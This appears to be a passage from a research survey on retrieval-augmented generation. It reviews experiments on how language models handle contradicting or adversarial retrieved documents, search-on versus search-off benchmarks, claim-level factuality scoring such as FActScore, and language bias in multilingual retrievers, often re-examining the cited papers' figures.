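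Plausibility may explain much of this gap. One of Longpre's altered passages puts Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, at the gates of heaven, but still calls her the keeper of the keys to the kingdom, a description that fits Saint Peter. One of Xie's passages calls Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites an official website and a royal palace as support. The claim is absurd, but nothing else in the passage contradicts it.

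Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference in coherence but did not test it directly, and the models also differed. Kortukov and colleagues note that another team used Longpre's name-swapping method on GPT-3 models and found that these models kept their own answers less often. Some of the apparent resistance to changing answers was therefore probably specific to the older models.

Kortukov and colleagues also tested the situation that retrieval is meant to fix, in which the model is wrong and a real document is right. They collected each model's wrong answers on six datasets, kept those that contradicted the document, and asked the questions again with the document in the prompt. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B repeated their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 2 7B misread the document much more often, replacing its old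 answer with a different wrong one about 21% of the time.

Models more often kept the answer they had given from memory when it also appeared in the document. When asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model answered Beyoncé from memory. It repeated that answer when given a document that names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether such mentions cause the error, the researchers added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of answers from memory that Llama 2 7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%.

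These results can't be compared directly with Longpre's, because they cover only questions the model first answered wrong from memory, and a wrong answer may be little more than a guess. When Jeripity Venkata reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer and then gave it a false statement, for example, the model adopted the false answer on 83% of the questions it had first answered wrong, but on only 57% of those it had answered right. The other four models in that test showed no clear difference.

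Competing sources also change the result. Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions and put one false sentence before each, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model received only the sentence and the question, much as in ordinary RAG. In the other, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and a new message presented the false sentence as a source contradicting that answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

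| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% |

The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but its results show 94.6% for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones.

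When a model has already stated its answer, familiarity with the subject makes it somewhat less likely to adopt a false one. In the condition closest to ordinary RAG, familiarity makes almost no difference, except for Llama. The models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so many of the false answers they adopted did not replace correct ones. But correct answers were also easy to replace. When the prompt merely reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the false one on 98% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The prompts did not ask the model to check the claim, so it may have assumed that the user wanted it to accept the claim.

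Adding more passages can strengthen the influence of either the passages or the model's memory. Jeripity Venkata cites Chen and colleagues' (2022) finding that models gave a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time when they received 50 to 100 passages. If the passages disagree, however, models tend to prefer one that matches their memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that repeating a contradictory passage made models rely on it more when the task called for using the passage. On tasks that required reporting both sides of a disagreement, the remaining errors favored the answer that appeared more often.

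**Task wording** had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When the instructions told the models to answer only from the document, all five gave the document's false answer every time. When the instructions instead warned of possible errors in the document and told the models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

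### What GPT-5.2's fall from 89.2% to 33.7% means

GPT-5.2 drops from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicts it, but these figures come from a narrower test than the summary suggests.

Sun and colleagues started with questions for which the source datasets accept more than one answer, because real texts disagree. They asked GPT-5.2 each question in several ways to find the answer it consistently preferred. They then made the questions multiple-choice and told the model to rely only on its own knowledge, but still put a passage in the prompt.

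| Passage in the prompt | GPT-5.2 gave its original answer |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8% |

One question is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model answers that a boulder made them, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did.

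The 89.2% was measured with a passage in the prompt that supported the model's answer, so it is not a score without retrieval. The 33.7% does not measure factual accuracy, because "correct" here means the answer the model had preferred before, and the contradicting passage supports another answer that the dataset also accepts. The result shows that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow an instruction to ignore the passage, and that it failed far more often when the passage was believable.

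GPT-5.5 followed a similar instruction 94% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's test. Differences between the models may partly explain this, as may differences in the material. A one-sentence false claim about who directed a film, with a warning about possible errors, is easier to ignore than a real passage on a disputed question. When Sun and colleagues varied the strength of their instruction, the scores changed, but plausible contradictions were still more harmful than implausible ones.

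### Health questions with helpful and harmful documents

A model that follows whatever text it is given is most dangerous when the text is wrong about something important. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested this with questions about whether a treatment works, using material from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search systems. Its 2020 health misinformation track covers COVID-19, and its 2021 track covers other conditions, with questions such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

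Human assessors had already judged the documents in both tracks. Helpful documents agree with the medical consensus and are credible, while harmful ones contradict it. The team kept the 22 questions from 2020 and the 27 from 2021 that had at least one document of each kind. They added adversarial documents that two team members and other colleagues had generated for an earlier study, designed to look credible while supporting the wrong answer. Some were reworked from existing pages, and others were new.

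They also worded each question in three ways. For a drug that does treat eczema, the supportive version says that the user's doctor recommended it, the neutral version simply asks whether it works, and the opposing version says that the user has heard the claim and doesn't believe it. A second model then judged whether each answer took the right position on the treatment. The results for GPT-4.1, with one document at a time, were:

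| Document | Wording supports the truth | Neutral wording | Wording opposes the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021, general health** | | | |
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial (range) | 2–73% | 4–63% | 2–60% |
| **2020, COVID-19** | | | |
| None | 90.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| Helpful | 93.3% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| Harmful | 79.4% | 70.3% | 67.9% |
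| Adversarial (range) | 31–90% | 19–86% | 16–83% |

The ranges cover six sets of adversarial documents. The set of new text written to support the wrong answer did the most damage. Reworded versions of harmful pages did less damage than the human-written originals.

The five other models, including GPT-5, followed much the same pattern. On the neutral 2021 questions, the six models scored between 63% and 89% without a document, and between 34% and 43% with a harmful one. A higher score without a document gave a model little protection, so the strongest models lost the most accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 81.6% to 43.4% with a harmful document, and to 2.6% with the most damaging adversarial set.

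All six models resisted false documents better on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. Another possible explanation is that the training data contained far more text about COVID-19 treatments than about, say, duct tape for warts. That would fit Jeripity Venkata's finding that well-known facts are harder to displace. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

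The paper reports that accuracy is always highest when the wording supports the truth and lowest when it opposes it, but its tables contain exceptions. With helpful COVID-19 documents, GPT-5 scored 86.0% when the wording supported the truth and 95.8% when it opposed it. The margins of error are also probably too small, because the paper counts each document as a separate observation even though up to ten helpful documents belong to the same question and there are only 49 questions.

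### Mixing good and bad documents

In a further test, GPT-4.1 received one helpful document and one false one. The test used the most damaging adversarial documents from 2021 and questions worded to support the truth. Accuracy was 1.7% with the false document alone, 39.1% when the helpful document came before it and 45.0% when it came after. Order made little difference here, as in the work by Cuconasu and colleagues. The researchers who ran the test describe helpful evidence as protective, and it did recover many answers. But GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% on these questions with no documents, so receiving both was still far worse than no retrieval.

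The balance of helpful and false passages mattered more. GPT-4.1's accuracy was usually close to 100% when eight of ten passages were helpful, but it fell as low as 0% on some of the 2021 questions when eight were false. The larger group also came first in the prompt, so number and order changed together, but the test with pairs suggests that number is the main cause.

The team also used a reranker to select the ten passages from all the documents. More than 90% of the selected passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 24.9% for 2020 and 13.0% for 2021. Most of that imbalance came from the collection itself, which had six adversarial documents for every helpful one and was nearly four-fifths adversarial overall. The result shows that the reranker did not filter out adversarial documents, but it does not estimate what a normal health search would return.

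### How planted passages differ from ordinary search results

The harm from misleading text depends on how often search returns it and how strongly it affects the model. Experiments with planted passages measure only the strength of the effect. A finding that one false sentence overturns 98% of correct answers implies little about everyday accuracy if such sentences rarely reach the model. Measuring how often they do requires real search results or observation of deployed chatbots.

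Ordinary search results often disagree, but usually less starkly. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran unambiguous factual questions through Google and had people read the top ten snippets. For about 25% of the questions, the snippets suggested more than one answer. For example, a search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album produced dates in 2003 and 2011 and "the end of the 2010s". Such answers can differ depending on which release is counted as the first album, even if no page contains a false statement.

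GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the answer key on 42.5% of questions with such conflicts and 54.1% of the others. That gap is much smaller than those in the health experiment, and conflict may not have caused all of it, since questions that produce conflicting results may be harder anyway. At least half of the results supported the same answer on only 29% of the questions with conflicts, whereas most tests that plant passages use a single passage or a fixed ratio.

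Learning to spot planted errors may not help a model with real web pages. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3, to identify altered passages before answering, and its score on questions with natural conflicts fell from 44.4% to 38.2%. They suspect the reason is that conflicting web pages do not resemble passages with a swapped name. Real search results also come with dates, publishers and other pages to compare, and an agent that doubts a claim can search again. Most of the experiments above removed those clues, so they may overstate the harm to a system that uses them well.

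## Comparisons of the same model with search on and off

Researchers can ask the same model the same questions with search off and then on. With search on, the model receives misleading passages as often as the search system actually returns them. This comparison shows whether search helped, but it usually doesn't explain the reason.

Search clearly helps recent models on short factual questions with findable answers. It helps less, or hurts, when a question has no definite answer or when the web does not state the answer directly. For long answers, the result also depends on how researchers count errors.

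### Answerable and unanswerable questions

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compares nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi-K2, on 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of these are about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lack essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state). The right response is to abstain, for example by saying the answer is unknown or asking what the user means. With search on, the models could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

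| Average of nine models | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |

The paper describes these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, but those figures are relative. In absolute terms, search produced a gain of 13.3 percentage points and a loss of 7.0.

Most of the loss came from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and only 27.5% with it. For the other eight models, correct abstention fell by 2.5 points on average, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.6. Their abstention fell by about 4 points on questions with false premises and about 4 on questions with missing details, but did not fall on questions about the unknown. A likely reason is that a search for the capital of Georgia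 returns pages about Tbilisi and Atlanta, either of which looks like an answer, while no page names the winner of a tournament that has not taken place.

Six of the models also searched three other collections. The cost column shows tokens per correct response, counting all the tokens a model wrote, a quarter of those it read and 500 for each search.

| Source | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Cost per correct response |
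|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% | 324 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Compared with current Wikipedia, noisy retrieval multiplied the cost by 3.6 but lowered the accuracy of answers by only 1.3 points and hardly affected abstention. Live web search produced the most correct answers and the fewest correct abstentions. Compared with no search, it raised accuracy by 12.5 points on answerable questions and lowered it by about 6 points on unanswerable ones. At those rates, search increases the total number of correct responses unless more than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but a user may mind a confident answer to an unanswerable question more than an unhelpful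 "I don't know".

On unanswerable questions, whether a model abstained was closely linked to the documents the search returned. A language model sorted these documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that signaled there was none. The six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of questions when every document seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when every document signaled that there was no answer. Documents of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the search results, since people write mostly about what is known. The link may not be entirely causal, because a question that attracts such documents may also be more obviously unanswerable.

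*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to browse the web. GPT-3 with a cautious prompt declined to comment on 49% of questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer and sometimes quoted unreliable sources. The two systems also differed in training, so search alone may not explain the difference.

### Stable facts and changing facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tests models on stable facts, which they may have learned in training, and on facts that changed after their training data ended, so they couldn't have learned the current answers. The paper's current version reports results from August 2026. The stable set has 783 questions about facts dated before May 2024, such as who held a post in a given year. The changing set has 288 questions in the present tense, such as who holds the post now. Each model could use its developer's built-in search up to twice per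 question, but didn't have to.

| Model | Stable facts, search off | Stable facts, search on | Changed facts, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

On stable facts, search added 32 to 33 points for the two smaller models and 14 to 15 for the larger ones, which had fewer errors to correct. On changed facts, every answer a model gave without searching was wrong, so all the correct answers in the last column are due to search. Even with search, the models got 29% to 39% of those questions wrong.

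Kale also counted how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were overturned among the stable questions on which each model searched. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 295 of its 438 wrong answers (67%) and overturned 33 of its 243 right ones (14%). In the PopQA experiment, GPT-3 corrected 26% of its wrong answers and overturned 29% of its right ones. At Haiku's rates, search would lower accuracy only for a model that could answer more than 83% of the questions correctly without it. The published counts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't match the accuracies in the table, so they can't be used for a similar estimate.

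Accuracy was lower on questions where the models searched more.

| Model | Stable: no search | Stable: one | Stable: two | Changed: one | Changed: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | 84.3% | 52.2% | 76.1% | 26.6% |

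Kale takes the figures for stable facts as a sign that unnecessary searches can do harm. They are weak evidence for that because the models chose when to search again. A model has little reason to search if it can already answer the question, or to search again if its first search finds a good page, so the questions with two searches are probably the hardest ones. Haiku's 12.5% is also just one correct answer out of eight.

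Varying the number of searches allowed is a better test because the questions stay the same. When *Over-Searching* did this with o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and leveled off after about seven, without a noticeable decline. But the model kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions.

Kale also asked the models to state their confidence. With search on, the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened for all four models, including from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5, and Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident. But overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-5's gap. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time with search, so claiming complete certainty on every question would have produced a gap of only 0.09. Either GPT-5 was underconfident on some questions or the calculation contains an error.

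### Why separate tests of memory and search can't be subtracted

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and search with different questions. The memory test has 2,104 questions that users care about and that Wikipedia can answer, such as the boiling point of a chemical. The search test has 1,884 questions that mostly require several steps or concern obscure subjects, and every model uses the same search engine. The scores below date from December 2025, so they don't include the strongest current models.

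| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: declined | Search: correct | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 5.1% | 60.0% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

Across all 15 models, memory scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%. A model that recalls facts poorly can still be fairly good at finding them. GPT-5 mini's memory score is low mainly because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. It gave wrong answers to only about a sixth.

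The difference between the two scores does not measure the effect of search, because the team filtered the questions differently for each test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 29 points higher on the search test than on the memory test. For the search test, the team had removed every question that this model answered correctly without search. Its score without search on the remaining questions would therefore be close to zero, and search raised it to 60.0%. For the memory test, the team kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly.

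Cheng and colleagues give one direct comparison. On an early version of the two-step questions built from Wikipedia, Gemini models of the time scored 30% with search off and 38% with it on. That gain is far smaller than those in Kale's tests, probably because the models had to identify an unnamed person or thing before they could look up the fact.

### Two tasks on which search gained little or did harm

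Jiang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *NoteVQA*, collected 252 questions with photos from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform, on subjects such as sick pets, houseplants and whether a piece of jewelry was genuine. The reference answers came from other users' replies. With search and browsing tools, the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B corrected 33 answers but gave wrong answers to 28 questions it had answered correctly without them, so accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 37.7%. The 95% interval for this change, calculated with the variance formula given earlier, is roughly −4 to +8 points, so the true effect could be a small loss.

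Some of the 61 changes may have had nothing to do with search. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and the researchers had used this model's consistency over ten runs to judge how difficult the questions were. A second run without search would show how many answers change by chance.

The task was also unusually hard to search for. The same model gained 14 to 43 points from search on ten other sets of questions about images, but on the Xiaohongshu questions, only 0.12% of its searches and 5.7% of its page visits produced useful evidence. Qwen also classified its own failures. In 111 of 157 wrong runs, it found that the agent had settled on a mistaken guess early and then looked for support, so additional search results may not lead the agent to correct its guess in such cases.

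The harm from search is clearer in numerical estimates. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They tested search on 25 questions from each of four datasets, covering personality, health and jobs. With search on, median error rose significantly for Claude Sonnet (by 140%) and Gemini Pro (by 77%). GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that comparison covered 32 questions and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Gemini Flash's error did not change significantly.

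The researchers calculated these statistics from raw data and chose ones that no source publishes in that form. A search could therefore return, at best, a related figure, perhaps for another year or age group, which may act much like a distracting passage. The results are a poor guide to how search affects questions about published facts, but people do ask chatbots for unpublished figures.

Hobor and colleagues suggest that search harms models that are already accurate and helps weaker ones, but Claude Sonnet does not fit that description. Without search, its median error on the full set of questions was about 80% of the true value, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2 at the same reasoning setting.

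Search may also lower accuracy on questions that depend more on reasoning than on a missing fact. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tools that included search, code execution and file reading. Its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 10.5% on questions that require several lookups, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science. A larger version of the model lost 6.5 points on GPQA. The researchers attribute the losses to retrieved text overriding the model's correct knowledge, but the other tools may also have contributed.

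### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score such an answer in three steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check each claim against a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

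Suppose a model writes this about a fictional scientist: "Ana Ruiz was a Chilean botanist, born in 1902, who discovered two orchids and won a national prize." The reference article also describes her as a Chilean botanist who discovered two orchids, but it gives her birth year as 1912 and doesn't mention a prize.

| Atomic claim | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz was Chilean | Yes |
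| She was a botanist | Yes |
| She was born in 1902 | No, the article gives 1912 |
| She discovered two orchids | Yes |
| She won a national prize | No, the article does not mention one |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. The last claim counts against the model even if Ruiz did win a prize, because the method measures whether the reference supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answered.

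The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps these assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies, but less so for disputed topics or for medical advice, where a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date.

Min and colleagues had human annotators apply the method to biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT, which had no search, scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, scored 71.5%. These were different systems, so the 13-point gap does not measure the effect of search alone.

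The score gap also understates how much less often PerplexityAI made unsupported claims than ChatGPT, because claims that annotators labeled irrelevant lower the score just as unsupported ones do. About 12% of PerplexityAI's claims were relevant but unsupported, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's. Another 16% of PerplexityAI's claims were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person.

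Both systems did worse on rarer people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, and PerplexityAI's fell by half. But Min and colleagues note that retrieval had made accuracy on short questions much less dependent on popularity. A biography needs many facts about one person, and a search engine may find only a few pages about someone obscure.

### Long answers with and without browsing

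In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) directly compared newer models with search on and off. They started conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, had another model ask two follow-up questions, and told the models to cite sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, where citations are rare, a whole response counted as a hallucination if it contained even one invented package or function.

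| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | Search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on programming. Each test covered at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so both increases could be due to chance.

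These rates count true claims with faulty citations as hallucinations, so they are higher than the share of false claims alone. Without search, a model must remember both a fact and a source that supports it, so part of the improvement with search comes from better citations. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell with search from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus.

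The remaining problem was mostly claims that cited real sources that did not support them. One model, for example, cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that it covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time. With search on, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims about research and 29.5% of Opus's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

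Search has much less to correct on widely documented topics. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which reports a hallucination rate of about 1% without browsing on LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long answers about well-known subjects. Search could lower that rate by at most about one percentage point, so its benefit in long answers depends heavily on how obscure and detailed the requested facts are.

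### Snippets and full pages

A snippet can be enough for a simple fact. Kale built a separate pipeline that always ran a Google search, summarized the titles and snippets of the top two results, and gave the summary to the model. On the changed facts, the four models scored 85% to 91% with this pipeline and 61% to 71% with their built-in search.

This result does not show that snippets are better than pages, because the two systems used different search engines and the built-in version let the model skip searching. GPT-5-mini skipped searching on 12.5% of these questions and got them all wrong, which could account for more than half of its 19-point deficit. In the more controlled *Semantics Delivery Network* test, well-chosen chunks beat both snippets and pages.

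Snippets seem less adequate for detailed claims, judging by a comparison of two automated fact-checkers. SAFE, which is widely used, reads only Google snippets, while one built by Fan and colleagues can open full pages and PDFs. They compared both with human judgments on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with people on whether a source supported the claim 81.8% of the time, and the full-text checker did so 87.9% of the time. The difference is about seven claims, and the checkers also differed in how they decided when to stop searching.

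A larger test, on 786 claims from biographies, had a similar result. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that SAFE agreed with people on 84.5% of the claims. A checker that first read a Wikipedia page, and used snippets only for claims the page did not support, agreed on 89.3% with a fifth as many searches per claim. The paper attributes this to snippets often lacking context and sometimes being misleading. A model writing an answer from snippets would face the same problem, although neither test measured that directly.

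### Short reference articles outside English

FActScore's labels matched people's labels on only 70.0% of the claims in the 786-claim test, because FActScore checked each claim against a single Wikipedia page while the people could use the whole web. For example, the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty does not list the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejects a true claim about the director. Such errors are more common when the reference article is shorter.

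Wikipedia articles in languages other than English are often much shorter. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied FActScore in nine languages by translating each answer into English and checking it against English Wikipedia. They then took biographies that people had already checked and replaced the English reference articles with translations from other editions of Wikipedia. The scoring error was near zero with English articles, fairly low with French, Spanish and German ones, and higher with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean ones. It grew steadily as the articles got shorter.

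The researchers also measured some of the longest biographies in each language. After translation into English, the average lengths were:

| Language | Article in that language | English article on the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,354 words | 6,896 words |
| Bengali | 2,772 words | 5,830 words |
| Korean | 1,521 words | 5,144 words |
| Swahili | 866 words | 5,003 words |

If the article about Ana Ruiz mentioned only her nationality and profession, the same answer would score 40% instead of 60%. Checking English answers against English Wikipedia and Swahili answers against Swahili Wikipedia could therefore show a factuality gap that comes largely from the references. Combining articles from several languages reduced the error, but that can't help when a person's only article is short.

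English references avoid this problem only for subjects that English Wikipedia covers well. Many local politicians, for example, have no English article at all.

### How precision can rise because the answer says less

FActScore measures only precision, not how many of the important facts an answer includes. If the model had written only that Ana Ruiz was a Chilean botanist, it would have scored 100%. The longer answer scored 60% but also included information about the orchids.

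Answer length alone can shift the score by several points. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at a requested length of about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. A system that wrote shorter answers with search on could therefore gain up to 4 points without retrieving anything useful.

Vague wording has a similar effect. Shafayat and colleagues point out that "attended MIT" and "attended a renowned university" count equally, though the first is more informative and easier to get wrong. In their tests, GPT-4 scored almost the same in Bengali (0.58) as in English (0.61), but its Bengali answers were shorter and contained fewer correct facts. They recommend considering the number of correct facts along with the score.

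By that standard, PerplexityAI still does better than ChatGPT. Its biographies were about as long as ChatGPT's but contained more claims, an average of 41 versus 35. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 29 supported claims per biography for PerplexityAI and 20 for ChatGPT. PerplexityAI also refused to answer less often, so it did not raise its score by avoiding more of the difficult people.

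The gains in *HalluHard* are harder to judge in this way. Fan and colleagues checked up to five randomly chosen claims from each response, partly so that a model could not score well by writing less. Sampling evens out the number of claims checked, but claims from a short, cautious answer are still more likely to be safe than claims from a long, detailed one. The drop in Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% is much larger than the effect of length on GPT-4o's biographies, so shorter answers are unlikely to explain all of it. But hallucination rates alone do not show whether users also received more correct information.

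## Experiments on how evidence is ranked across languages

The answer to a question asked in Thai may appear only in English or German pages, so some systems search several languages and merge the results into a single ranking. In the break-even rule, the quality of that ranking determines r, the chance that the model receives a passage containing the answer. If ranking works worse for some languages, retrieval could help a model in English but hurt it in those languages, even with the same documents.

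### How a system scores passages in several languages

A multilingual dense retriever uses one encoder to turn text in all its languages, often about 100, into lists of numbers. It ranks passages by their cosine similarity to the query, which is higher when the two lists point in more nearly the same direction. Ideally, a sentence and its translation get almost the same numbers, so a Thai query can match a German passage even if they share no words. BM25 can't match text without shared words. In *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) tested BM25 with English queries and Chinese documents, and on two of three datasets it never ranked the right document in the top ten.

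The rerankers in the experiments below are mostly cross-encoders, which read the query and one passage together and produce a single score.

Both components score each passage separately, and the system sorts the passages by score. This works within one language as long as more relevant passages score higher, but across languages, equally relevant passages must also get equal scores. Suppose a score consists of relevance plus a bonus for the passage's language.

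| Passage | Relevance | Language bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, contains the answer | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| English, on topic, no answer | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The German passage would rank first among German passages, but it ranks below the English one in a joint list. Real encoders can produce scores that look as if a bonus had been added, although they don't calculate one separately.

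Lawrie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Approaches to Multilingual Information Retrieval*, tested for language bias with documents in five European languages. They reasoned that in an unbiased system, relevant documents' scores would follow the same distribution in every language. Every system they tested failed this test for some queries. The worst had learned relevance only from English examples, and its scores differed between English and another language for 15% to 30% of queries, depending on the language, compared with at most 12% for the other systems. *Synergistic Approach for Simultaneous Optimization of Monolingual, Cross-lingual, and Multilingual Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a baseline system that placed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked versions of the same relevant document 410 ranks apart on average.

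### Why equally relevant passages get different scores

Training data is one reason. BGE-M3, an open retriever used in most of the experiments below, covers 194 languages, but English makes up 43.9% of its training data and Chinese 20.5% (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*). The other 192 languages share the remaining 36%. Lawrie and colleagues' English-trained system favored English documents. Training it on translated examples, with several languages mixed in each batch, reduced the bias.

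**Language matching** can also affect ranking, because an encoder may treat a passage as more relevant when it is in the same language as the query. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) wrote documents about an invented festival and an invented war, so that no model could know the subjects. They translated the documents into English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and had eight commercial retrieval models rank them. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the query, compared with about 20% if language had made no difference.

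When no document was in the query's language, OpenAI's newer models favored English, but an older OpenAI model and several Voyage models tended to favor Arabic. Goworek and colleagues also found that Multilingual-E5 favored the query's language almost as strongly as BM25 did, while another encoder, Nomic, retrieved documents in different languages nearly evenly. On their hardest dataset, Nomic placed the right document in the top 100 for 82.6% of queries, compared with 48.3% for Multilingual-E5. Language bias therefore depends on how developers train an encoder and is not inherent in dense retrieval.

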